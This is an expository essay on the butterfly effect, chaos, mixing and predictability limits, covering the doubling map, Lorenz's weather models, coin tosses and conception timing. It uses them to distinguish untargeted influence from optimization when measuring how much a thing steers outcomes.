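# The butterfly effect and measures of optimization: large influence without a target

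## Sensitive dependence and the puzzle it sets for measuring influence

The butterfly effect is the popular name for a property of certain physical systems: a very small change now makes a large difference later. In the usual illustration, a butterfly flaps its wings in South America, and weeks later a tornado forms in Texas that would not have formed if the butterfly had kept still. The image comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Mathematicians and physicists call the property sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and they find it in models of fluids, animal populations and many other systems.

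Sensitive dependence causes trouble for a natural way to measure a thing's influence. The method compares the world as it is with the world as it would have been without that thing, and takes the size of the difference. By this standard a butterfly is enormously influential, and so is almost any small event, such as a sneeze. But a butterfly in Brazil isn't trying to change anything in Texas. Anyone who uses this comparison to measure how strongly something steers the world must first distinguish steering from this kind of untargeted influence.

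### States, trajectories and what would have happened

A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed. The atmosphere's state includes the temperature, pressure and wind everywhere or, in the strictest sense, the position and motion of every particle. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that a system passes through from one starting state. In a deterministic system, each state has only one possible continuation, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Chaos* (2008) calls unique evolution.

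A *perturbation* is a small change to the state a system would otherwise be in. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The butterfly case involves both. Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophical paper on whether the flap causes the tornado, compares two trajectories whose starting states differ only in the butterfly. The rest of the atmosphere has to match exactly, because a difference in even one gust elsewhere would also grow, and nobody could then attribute the later divergence to the wings.

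An *outcome* is whatever one cares about at the later time, such as a tornado in Texas on a given day. It is a *coarse description*, meaning that it picks out large-scale features and ignores the exact positions of particles, so a vast number of states count as the same outcome. Two trajectories can differ in the position of every air molecule and still both contain the tornado.

### How a small difference grows

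Sensitive dependence means that nearly identical starting states lead to very different later states. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a weak and a strong version. The weak version requires only that, however close to a given state one looks, some neighboring state eventually ends up more than a fixed distance away. That could happen slowly, and it could happen for only a few freak neighbors. In the strong version almost every neighbor separates, and the separation grows exponentially:

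d(t) ≈ d(0)·e^(λt)

Here d(0) is the size of the perturbation, d(t) is the distance between the two trajectories after time t, and λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Small differences grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

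The exponent is an average, and the growth can be very uneven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an uncertainty that is multiplied by 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. It grows 32-fold in total, which averages to a doubling per step, even though it shrinks on the third step.

The doubling map is simple enough to work through by hand. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4. We can compare two runs of the map, one starting from 0.2 and the other from a number one billionth larger.

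| Step | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.200000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.800001024 | 0.000001024 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.201048576 | 0.001048576 |
| 27 | 0.6 | 0.734217728 | 0.134217728 |
| 29 | 0.4 | 0.936870912 | 0.536870912 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.873741824 | 0.073741824 |
| 33 | 0.4 | 0.989934592 | 0.589934592 |

The starting number 0.2 keeps the arithmetic easy because it repeats every four steps, while almost all other starting numbers never repeat. The difference doubles at each of the first 29 steps, growing from 10^-9 to about 0.54. This doubling corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, or about 0.693 per step, and the formula also gives 0.54 at t = 29.

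The mechanism is easier to see in binary. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part removes the digit that crossed the binary point. A change of one billionth first appears in the thirtieth binary digit. After 29 doublings, that digit is the first after the point and determines whether the number is above or below one half.

The difference stops doubling at step 30. Until then, both runs had dropped a whole number at the same steps, which left the difference unchanged, but at step 30 only the second run drops one. The difference falls to 0.07 and then fluctuates. It could not have kept doubling, because both numbers lie below 1 and the formula gives a difference of about 1,100 by step 40. This is *saturation*, the point at which two trajectories are as far apart as two randomly chosen states, so their difference stops growing. Here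 that distance averages about a third. Larger systems also saturate. According to *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents*, the perturbed trajectory loses all correlation with the original but stays inside the same bounded region, so the difference levels off near the size of that region. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) describes the same sequence for errors in models of the atmosphere, which grow at the rate of the largest exponent while they are small and saturate later.

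*Predictability*, a review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, gives the time for a difference δ to reach some tolerance Δ as roughly (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ). In the doubling map, a difference of 10^-9 passes 0.1 after 26.6 steps, which agrees with the table. If the original difference is a thousand times smaller, it takes 36.5 steps. A forecaster who measures a thousand times more precisely therefore gains only ten more steps. This also creates a puzzle for anyone measuring influence, because a push a thousand times weaker takes only ten steps longer to show, and after that its effect is as large as that of the stronger push.

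### Chaos, randomness and the tossed coin

A chaotic system must stay within bounds as well as depend sensitively on its starting point. The rule "multiply by 1.1" also drives neighboring numbers apart exponentially, but it isn't chaotic, because it sends them off toward infinity without any complicated behavior. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026), a paper on learning chaotic dynamics from data, defines chaotic systems as deterministic systems that stay within limits over the long run, never settle into a repeating cycle, and depend sensitively on where they started. Many authors describe the mechanism as stretching and folding. In the doubling map, doubling stretches the distances between numbers, and dropping the whole-number part brings the results back between 0 and 1.

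There is no agreed definition beyond this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists counterexamples to all the main candidates. *Diffusion as a Signature of Chaos* (2025) gives a counterexample that matters for questions of influence, in which two trajectories of a simple rule called the tent map start at 0.80 and 0.81. The Lyapunov exponent is positive, with a Lyapunov time of about 5.5 steps, yet the trajectories stay close indefinitely because the gap between them alternately grows and shrinks. A positive exponent is therefore good evidence, but not a guarantee, that a small act will eventually make a big difference.

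Chaos is also different from randomness. Suppose someone runs the doubling map from a typical starting number and writes down only whether each result is below or above one half. The list will look like a record of coin tosses, but it consists of the starting number's binary digits in order, and a second run from exactly the same number will produce the same list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats chance as a property of the process that produces an outcome and randomness as a property of a sequence of outcomes. In these terms, the doubling map produces a random-looking sequence by a process that involves no chance.

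In a deterministic chaotic system, the question of what would have happened without the butterfly's flap has a definite answer, even if nobody could ever work it out. If the system contains real randomness, we have to decide whether the random events come out the same way with and without the flap. Boffetta and colleagues note that both choices are physically relevant and can give very different results.

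A tossed coin is a harder case because it is deterministic and sensitive but, in its ordinary form, not chaotic. If a coin spinning end over end leaves the thumb at 2.5 meters per second and lands in the hand without bouncing, it stays in the air for about half a second. At 38 turns per second, it makes about 19 turns. Launching it just 6 or 7 centimeters per second faster adds another half turn, which reverses the result, and no one can control their thumb that precisely. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes the general pattern, an account that goes back to the mathematician Joseph Keller. The possible combinations of speed and spin divide into bands of heads and bands of tails, which get narrower as the toss gets more vigorous.

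But the error in a coin toss grows only in proportion to the time in the air. Changing the launch speed by one part in a billion changes the coin's final angle by about 19 billionths of a turn, which will not alter the result unless the toss was already almost exactly on the edge of a band. *Randomness of the tossed coin* (Kapitaniak, 2012) explains that the bands for Keller's kind of coin have smooth edges, so a small enough error does not change the outcome of a toss away from an edge. *Chaotic dynamics of a bouncing coin* (2016) proves that a two-dimensional model of a repeatedly bouncing coin is chaotic, but real coins lose energy too quickly for this chaos to develop very far. *How Chaotic (or Random) Is the Dice Throw?* (Strzalko, Grabski and colleagues, 2011) puts the usual number of bounces below ten and describes the sensitivity of such games as high but finite.

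A coin's starting position slightly affects how it lands. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, recorded 350,757 flips by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coins landed on the side they had started on 50.8% of the time. A physical model had predicted about 51%. According to the model, most people make the coin wobble slightly, so it spends more of its flight with the starting side up. The bias varied a lot from person to person.

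A coin toss magnifies a difference by a limited amount and stops once there is a result. The atmosphere keeps magnifying any difference, however small, until the difference saturates. Park makes the same distinction and calls coins and dice "quasi-chaotic".

### Three devices and a storm

Optimization here means moving the world toward outcomes that rank high on some ordering, such as a person's preferences or how close a storm comes to a particular bay. It need not involve a conscious mind.

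The following thought experiment has three versions. In each, a device sits on a small island near a stretch of ocean where storms form, some weeks before one of them comes ashore.

In the first version the device is a stone. The storm comes ashore at a fishing village, and if someone had taken the stone away beforehand it would have come ashore at the same village. (A real stone deflects a little wind. The story leaves that aside and treats the stone as doing nothing at all.)

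In the second version, the device is a motor that flaps a paddle. It has no instruments and keeps the same rhythm whatever the weather. The small eddies from the paddle grow, and the storm, which would otherwise have hit the village, comes ashore 400 kilometers north of it. The atmosphere acts as a *chaotic amplifier*, a system that turns tiny differences into large ones without favoring any particular result.

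The third device measures the air around it, calculates what a given puff will lead to, and releases puffs that steer the storm to an empty bay 300 kilometers south of the village. On another occasion, the weather starts out differently and the storm would have gone elsewhere if left alone, but the device again steers it to the bay. *Targeting* means making some outcomes more likely than others in a consistent direction, as this device does. The puzzle does not depend on whether anyone could build such a machine.

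The *paired difference* is how far apart two exact runs end up, one with an act and one without it, all else being equal. Removing the stone does not move the landing place, removing the paddle moves it by 400 kilometers, and removing the steering device moves it by 300. The measure correctly identifies the stone as the device that does nothing, but it ranks the paddle above the steering device, even though only the steering device is optimizing anything.

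We can't tell the two devices apart by how hard they push. They could stir the air with the same force, and in a chaotic system a weaker push mostly just takes longer to have a noticeable effect.

Another response to the puzzle is to deny that the paddle has any effect. *The other butterfly effect*, a short blog post, claims that a flap usually has no effect, even in a chaotic system. The post offers no evidence for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the strong form of sensitive dependence, in which almost every small change grows. The post makes a better point when it warns that a system can be very sensitive and still be very hard to steer. People who learn about chaos tend to look for the one small push that will bring about the result they want. The paddle has a large effect on where the storm goes but no control over it. The paired difference measures that effect, and the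 puzzle is to find a measure of control.

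## From a wingbeat to weather, births and history

The doubling map is only arithmetic, and the island story relies on the assumption that small eddies can move a storm. A real wingbeat can change who is born, or how an election goes, only through a series of physical and biological steps. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but support for the others comes from computer models or an argument about probability.

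### Molecules

In 1978 the physicist Michael Berry estimated that the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe is enough to upset the motion of molecules in a gas. After about 56 collisions, it would change which molecules collide.

The calculation treats molecules as hard balls. If something nudges a molecule sideways by a tiny distance, it hits the next molecule at a slightly different point and bounces off at a slightly different angle. Over the flight to the following collision, that angle turns into a larger sideways shift. The climate physicist Tim Palmer reworks the calculation (Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*) and gives the growth as:

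Δθ_M ≈ (l/R)^M · Δθ_1

Here Δθ_1 is the first change in the molecule's direction, Δθ_M is the change at the Mth collision, l is the average distance between collisions and R is the molecule's radius. Air molecules travel hundreds of times their own radius between collisions, so each collision greatly magnifies the change. Once Δθ_M gets close to 1 radian (about 57 degrees), the molecule flies in a different direction and hits molecules it would have missed.

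At a distance of 10^26 meters, an electron accelerates a molecule by about 10^-92 meters per second squared. In the billionth of a second before the next collision, this changes the molecule's direction by something like 10^-100. The electron pulls neighboring molecules almost equally, and moving them all together would not change any collisions, so only the difference in pull between them matters. That difference is 33 powers of ten smaller than the pull itself, which reduces the starting error by the same factor. The table gives the number of collisions before the molecule's direction is completely different.

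| Growth per collision | Using the whole pull | Using only the difference in pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 | 133 |
| 60 times | 56 | 75 |
| 100 times | 50 | 67 |
| 1,000 times | 33 | 44 |

Making the disturbance 33 powers of ten weaker adds only a third to the count. The published figures therefore stay close together even though their assumptions differ. Palmer gets about 50 collisions, and notes from PPPL, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, give about 60. By the estimate of Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, a molecule in air collides about five billion times a second, so even 133 collisions take less than 30 billionths of a second. (Gravity travels at the speed of light, so the count starts only when the electron's pull arrives.)

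People often retell the result as a fact about pool. In a passage from Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* that O'Reilly reproduces, the 56th impact is between billiard balls, and the pull of a person standing beside the table matters by the ninth. In *Can Your Gravitational Pull Affect Your Game of Pool?*, Allain simulated a chain of nine balls with a 68-kilogram player 4 centimeters from the cue ball. The player's gravity moved the last ball's final position by only 0.019 millimeters. Allain suggested that Berry might have been wrong, but noted that the arrangement of the balls was arbitrary. The shift may have been small because the balls were close together. In Allain's simplest setup they start 20 centimeters apart, about seven times a ball's radius, so an error has little distance over which to grow.

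A more serious weakness is that real molecules are not hard balls. The electron shifts a molecule by about 10^-110 meters before its next collision. Givental points out that quantum mechanics leaves positions undefined below roughly 10^-17 meters, and that lengths below 10^-35 meters may have no physical meaning. On this view, a gas molecule has no exact path for the electron to alter, and the classical description of its motion stops making sense after about a hundred-millionth of a second. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, adds that a perfectly isolated quantum system cannot be chaotic. Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically, and Berry estimates that quantum effects would suppress the chaos after about 37 years if nothing disturbed the moon. Sunlight constantly disturbs it, which destroys those effects and lets the chaos continue.

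The electron calculation is strong evidence about a model gas but weak evidence about any actual electron. A butterfly's wings push an enormous number of molecules directly, so its influence doesn't have to depend on such tiny differences.

### From molecules to eddies

Rearranging the molecules in a room changes the wind very slightly. A cubic millimeter of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, and their individual motions almost cancel out. If all of those molecules end up in different places, the average wind in that cubic millimeter typically changes by a few millionths of a meter per second.

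The best evidence that a difference that small can reach the scale of weather comes from a model much simpler than real air, which Dmytro Bandak and colleagues described in *Physical Review Letters* in 2024. The model represents turbulence by following the motion at each size of eddy without simulating the whole flow. In it, random molecular motion alone was enough to change the largest eddies within a few turnover times, where a turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to go around once. The researchers said the result still needs to be confirmed in the full equations of fluid motion.

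### Lorenz's weather

The evidence is much better from this scale up. *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell, 2025) describes how Edward Lorenz, running a weather model with a dozen variables in 1961, repeated a run with the value .506127 rounded to .506 and got completely different weather. Lorenz later recalled that the difference doubled about every four simulated days and that all resemblance disappeared sometime in the second month. This is consistent with the size of the rounding error, which was about one part in 4,000 and would grow as large as the value itself after twelve doublings, or 48 days.

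In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz reduced the problem to three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

The variable x is the speed at which the fluid turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the Lyapunov exponent is positive, and the fluid keeps reversing direction at irregular intervals without ever settling into a cycle.

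Many people trace the butterfly effect to this paper. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, argues that the name belongs to a stranger result, which Lorenz published in 1969 and described informally in a talk in 1972. The talk's title was the question of whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. As Park points out, Lorenz replied that if a flap can help produce a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one.

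The 1969 paper is about motions of different sizes. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometers across contains clouds, and the clouds contain small turbulent eddies. Errors in the position and strength of the large system double in about three days, while errors in the clouds double within hours and those in the eddies even faster. An error that starts in the eddies soon saturates there, but because the motions affect one another, it spreads to the clouds, where it grows more slowly, and then to the large system.

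Palmer illustrates the consequence with round numbers. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and ignore whatever happens inside each one. Suppose that a model with perfect observations can forecast large weather systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model include smaller motions, but if errors in these motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. An infinite number of halvings gives

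7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

In Lorenz's 1963 model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like by measuring the starting state precisely enough. In his 1969 account, however, no improvement short of perfect measurement extends the forecast past a fixed limit. He estimated that limit at about an hour for the motions of individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

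This makes the puzzle about influence harder. In the doubling map, a push a thousand times weaker took ten more steps to show. If Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, weakening a small push hardly delays its effect on the large-scale weather.

When Palmer was writing, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. But modern weather models behave as if there were a limit close to Lorenz's. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran two high-resolution models with nearly identical starting states. They concluded that making the starting errors ten times smaller could extend useful forecasts of daily weather by up to five days, and put the limit at around two weeks.

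Two weeks is an average. Palmer notes that predictability depends on the state of the atmosphere, and forecasters estimate it by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and watching how quickly they spread apart. Park adds that how errors grow from scales of a few kilometers to thousands varies widely. A flap in a calm week might take longer to matter than one beside a developing thunderstorm.

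### The dispute over real butterflies

Some atmospheric scientists accept all this about weather but still deny that an actual butterfly can make a difference. Pielke, Shen and Zeng argued in *Butterfly effects* (*Physics Today*, 2024) that friction damps the disturbance from a flap before it can grow. The swirls from a butterfly's wings are only centimeters across, and the stickiness of air stops such small swirls within seconds, turning their energy into heat. Roger Pielke gave Campbell "a categorical NO" on whether a flap could lead to a tornado thousands of kilometers away.

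All of this is consistent with the atmosphere being chaotic. In 1991, Xubin Zeng and Pielke were themselves among the researchers who used weather records to estimate how quickly similar states of the atmosphere move apart.

Friction does damp the swirl from a wingbeat, but that doesn't show that the later weather would be the same. When the swirl stops, the air is slightly warmer than it would have been, and its molecules are in different places. This smaller difference can start growing again in turbulent air. If friction cuts the difference to a millionth of its original size, twenty doublings will restore it, and a doubling takes only seconds in the small eddies of turbulent air near the ground. Friction would then delay the butterfly's effect on the weather by a few minutes in a process that takes two weeks.

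This reply assumes that the difference reaches turbulent air, and that motions too small for any weather model to include pass errors to larger ones, as Lorenz described. Bo-Wen Shen told Campbell that the butterfly is a metaphor that nobody has proved or disproved. Richard Anthes, a former head of a large American atmospheric research consortium, said that not all butterflies make a difference. Doing the experiment properly would require two identical atmospheres. The physicist Douglas Stanford told Gizmodo that the effect is real but hard to detect, and suggested that noticing it would take a time machine.

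Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "effect". Pielke is right that no organized disturbance travels from the wings to Texas and that the flap supplies none of the tornado's energy. But the paired difference only requires that the atmospheres with and without the flap eventually contain different weather, and the evidence on how errors grow makes this likely for most flaps.

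### What machine-learning forecasts add

Machine-learning weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of fluid motion. They forecast well, so some researchers have used them to test Lorenz's limit, with conflicting results.

Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model, with a conventional physics-based model called ICON. As Palmer describes the experiment, they ran forecasts from two starting states that differed by about as much as real measurement error, then made the difference a thousand times smaller and repeated the comparison. In ICON, the smaller difference grew very quickly at first, especially at high resolution, as Lorenz's account predicts. In Pangu-Weather, it barely grew. Selz and Craig warned that anyone relying on Pangu-Weather would wrongly conclude that there is no limit to how far ahead weather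 can be forecast.

Palmer argues that the model could not have learned this behavior because its training data contain no examples of tiny errors growing. In those data, errors at the smallest scales are already about as large as they can get.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, challenged the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, a Google model, for dates throughout 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. Then they worked backward through the model to find small changes to the starting state that would have improved the forecast. These changes reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. Hakim (2025) put the limit at about 35 days or more in slides for a talk, *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*.

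Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting state. For *30-day forecast* in *Science*, Voosen (2025) consulted experts who cautioned that the adjusted states may not match the real atmosphere and could instead be compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, where the error fell by at most 21% and the benefit peaked at four days. So some of the adjustment corrected real errors in the starting state, but much of it seems to have been specific to GraphCast. And if tiny errors grow as slowly in GraphCast as they do in Pangu-Weather, a long forecast range in GraphCast is weak evidence about the range in the real atmosphere.

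*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) reported that machine-learning models that remain stable over long runs produce different weather from different starting states and do not simply repeat patterns from their training. A chaotic model has to do this, but a model in which very small errors grow much too slowly could do it too. The two-week figure still has the better support.

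### Who is born

A change in the weather changes people's days. Someone stays indoors because of rain, or gets home ten minutes late because of a delayed train. Most of these changes are trivial, but conception is extremely sensitive to timing.

A man typically releases about 200 million sperm at once. Each carries one chromosome from each of his 23 pairs, which allows about 8.4 million combinations (2^23), and the exchange of material between paired chromosomes makes practically every sperm unique. If a couple has sex a few minutes earlier or later, or moves differently, the sperm start in different positions and mix differently with the surrounding fluid. Sperm can survive for several days before one fertilizes an egg, which leaves time for small differences to affect which one does.

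If the change in timing amounts to picking a sperm at random again, the chance that the same one fertilizes the egg is about one in 200 million. This estimate may be too simple, since some sperm swim better than others. But even if only the few hundred sperm that normally get close to the egg ever had a chance, the original would fertilize it less than 1% of the time. The child would be of the other sex in about half of all cases.

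No one has run the same conception twice, so this is an argument about odds. The margin is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the numbers were substantially wrong. How soon a given couple's timing changes is uncertain. A remote household might go on as before for a while after the weather diverges, but about 360,000 babies are born worldwide every day, and within a year or so of the wingbeat, nearly all newborns would be different people from those who would have been born without it.

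The philosopher Derek Parfit made the dependence on timing famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He claimed that a person would never have existed if their parents had not conceived them within a month of when they did. A month is a conservative figure, because conceiving that much earlier or later would normally involve a different egg as well as a different sperm. Parfit argued that the claim holds on most views about what makes someone the same person. He also asked how many people could truthfully say that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

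### Brains and decisions

People who already exist could also behave differently, and not just because of the weather. A disturbance might grow inside the brain itself.

Michael London and colleagues (2010) studied how a single extra spike, the brief electrical pulse that a nerve cell sends to other cells, affects the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers in anesthetized rats. They estimated that one extra spike in a cell leads to about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to. They based this estimate on how often one small input made a cell fire and on how many cells each cell connects to. They also found that triggering a single spike produced a detectable rise in activity nearby.

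At that rate, a small difference should soon change which cells fire, and when, across a large part of the network. But London and colleagues did not measure whether the rat did anything differently, and their conclusion gives a reason to doubt that it did. They argued that a brain this sensitive can't rely on the exact timing of individual spikes, and that the cortex probably carries information in how often cells fire. Average firing rates can stay the same while the detailed pattern of spikes changes completely.

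The wider evidence is similarly mixed. AI Impacts' literature review *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds chaotic behavior in single nerve cells from sea slugs and lobsters. Activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the rabbit recognizes a smell it has learned. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of a whole human brain in ordinary conditions are chaotic or merely noisy. AI Impacts also points out that a non-chaotic level between molecules and behavior could average out the disturbances below it.

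The argument holds even if brains aren't chaotic, because a perfectly predictable person will still act differently if the rain starts an hour earlier. Some technology speeds up the effect even more. The blog post *A butterfly's view of probability* traces the distant electron's influence through the air to a website that generates random numbers from atmospheric noise. These numbers change the order of the songs in the writer's playlist, and then the writer's mood and choice of words, all within minutes. The post offers this as a plausible story, without measurements. Its best point is that people have built devices specifically to turn microscopic noise into visible differences.

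### Separate histories of one market

Different weather, babies and decisions change the details of history. It is much harder to say how far they would change its broad course. AI Impacts reports chaos in traffic flow and some doubtful evidence of it in financial markets, and notes that historians still disagree about whether one person can have a lasting effect on history.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) ran several copies of a small market, which nobody can do with a century of history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they invited 14,341 people to a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without information about other people's choices. The experimenters randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds",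 where they could see how many earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world began at zero.

The worlds produced different hits. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. When the experimenters made the download counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, the most popular songs pulled further ahead and success became harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

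This is good evidence that early chance differences can decide which song becomes a hit when people copy one another. It is weaker evidence for the butterfly effect, because the worlds contained different people, hundreds in each, and so differed from the start by far more than a wingbeat. To test sensitive dependence, the experimenters would have needed the same visitors, arriving in the same order, with only one click changed. The experiment also lasted only weeks, on a website that offered nothing people needed, so it doesn't show that a war or an industrial revolution is as easy to redirect as a music chart.

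### What a wingbeat leaves alone

A wingbeat hardly changes some things, and one today will not cancel any eclipse that people now alive could see. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, quotes Henri Poincaré's remark from 1908 that people find it natural to pray for rain but would think it ridiculous to pray for an eclipse. The motions of the Sun, Moon and Earth determine when eclipses happen, and over a human lifetime small errors in those motions grow roughly in proportion to time. According to Givental, an error of 10^-35 per second in the frequency of a regular oscillation would still be negligible after the age of the universe. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but small differences in them take about five million years to grow by a factor of e.

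Tides are predictable for the same reason. A storm can push extra water onto a coast, so a butterfly might change the height of the sea at a harbor on a particular afternoon, but the tide itself would still rise and fall on schedule.

In a more ordinary example from the PPPL notes, no amount of flapping can make it snow in New York City in July, because the tilt of the Earth and the heat of the Sun keep the city too warm. But a butterfly can make it rain on July 28 instead of July 30, or on six days of the month instead of seven. One July may therefore be slightly wetter or drier than it would have been, while the average over many Julys stays the same.

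## Why outcomes change while their probabilities do not

A wingbeat can move New York's rain from one July day to another without making July any wetter on average. Similarly, cutting a shuffled deck puts a different card on top, but the chance that the top card is the ace of spades stays one in 52.

The paired difference compares two exact runs. It is large for the extra cut, because the players get different hands. The *distribution difference*, which is how much adding or removing an act changes the probabilities of outcomes, is zero for the extra cut. Given enough time, almost any small act in a chaotic system resembles the extra cut in both respects.

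### Ink in water

This happens because of a property called *mixing*. The physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs introduced the idea in 1902, and Park explains it with Gibbs's comparison to a drop of ink in a glass of water. Stirring draws the ink out into threads, which fold over one another and get thinner. Eventually any region that takes up 5% of the glass holds about 5% of the ink, wherever the drop went in.

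In this comparison, the glass stands for all the states a system could be in. The drop stands for every starting state that fits some description, such as "this butterfly flaps its wings at noon", and stirring stands for the laws that carry each state forward in time. An outcome, such as a tornado in Texas a month later, is a region of the glass. Its probability is the share of the ink inside that region. A system is mixing if, for any two ordinary regions A and B,

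lim (t→∞) P(B_t | A_0) = P(B)

Here A_0 means that the system starts in A, and B_t means that it is in B at time t. P(B) is the probability of B for someone who knows nothing about the starting state. In a mixing system, it also equals the fraction of time the system spends in B over a very long run, so it could be estimated from a long record of tornadoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) interprets the condition to mean that A becomes less relevant to B as the time between them grows, so knowing that A happened changes the probability of B less.

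Stretching causes sensitive dependence by pulling nearby states apart, and it also causes mixing by drawing out a small cluster of states until the cluster reaches everywhere. Proving that a realistic system mixes is very hard, and nobody has done it for the atmosphere. Park assumes, based on simple models and weather records, that the weather is at least approximately chaotic in this sense.

### The doubling map with an uncertain start

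Both effects are easy to calculate for the doubling map. Suppose the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that begins at 0.2 and is 2^-20 (about a millionth) wide, and someone then shifts the number up by 10^-9. The table gives the chance that the result is above one half, with and without the shift. The last column repeats the gap between the two earlier exact runs, which started from 0.2 and 0.200000001.

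| Step | Width of the range of possible values | Chance of being above one half, no shift | Chance with the shift | Gap between the exact runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000095 | 0% | 0% | 0.000000001 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 100% | 100% | 0.000001 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 80.0% | 79.9% | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 1 (all possible values) | 50% | 50% | 0.001 |
| 29 | 1 (all possible values) | 50% | 50% | 0.54 |

By step 20 the range has doubled in width 20 times and covers everything from 0 to 1 exactly once, as does the shifted range. From then on the shift has no effect on the probability of any outcome, but at step 29 the two exact runs are more than 0.5 apart.

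At step 29, the shift changes the result for more than nine in ten of the possible starting numbers. It moves about 46% of them from below one half to above it and another 46% from above to below, so the chance of ending up above one half stays at 50%. (Step 29 is an extreme case. At step 30 the shift changes the result for only 15% of starting numbers, and over many steps the average is about half.)

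Knowing a number to within 2^-20 roughly means knowing its first 20 binary digits. Each step removes the leading digit, so after 20 steps only unknown digits remain. Adding a fixed amount then changes the number, but its digits could still be anything, so the probabilities stay the same.

The shift does change the probabilities before step 20, but never by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, because the shift is only about a thousandth of the width of the original range. Its effect is predictable at first, when it is tiny compared with everything else that is unknown, but becomes unpredictable before it grows large.

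### Tornadoes set off and tornadoes prevented

In his 1972 talk, Lorenz pointed out that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can set off a tornado, then so can every earlier and later flap, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of far more powerful creatures, including people. Since a flap can prevent a tornado as easily as cause one, he proposed that over the years tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order in which weather events happen.

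An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a tornado has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a certain county on a certain day. Imagine a million atmospheres in slightly different exact states a month or more beforehand, and run each of them twice, once with a flap and once without. If the two runs end up as different as two atmospheres picked at random, the results will be roughly these:

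| | Tornado without the flap | No tornado without the flap |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornado with the flap** | 1 | 999 |
| **No tornado with the flap** | 999 | 998,001 |

The flap sets off 999 tornadoes and prevents 999 others, so there are 1,000 tornadoes either way. In 999 of the 1,000 atmospheres with both the flap and a tornado, the tornado would not have happened without the flap. This is what Park means by saying that the tornado depends counterfactually on the flap even though its probability is the same either way. Theories of causation differ on whether this dependence makes the flap a cause.

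This kind of dependence requires tornadoes to be rare. Park contrasts them with sunshine in the Mojave Desert. If the sun shines there 95% of the time, a sunny day would very probably have been sunny without the flap too. The flap still matters in a weaker sense, because some small changes to it would have led to clouds.

### How fine the pattern gets

Park's own claim is stricter than the example, because it keeps the rest of the atmosphere exactly as it was and varies only the butterfly. There are many exact ways for a butterfly to flap and many exact ways for it to sit still. Some of them lead to the tornado and the others don't. Park pictures the two groups as two cookies covered in tiny sprinkles, where the sprinkles are the wing movements that lead to the tornado. The sprinkles are so small and so evenly scattered that both cookies have the same proportion of them:

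P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k) ≈ P(tornado)

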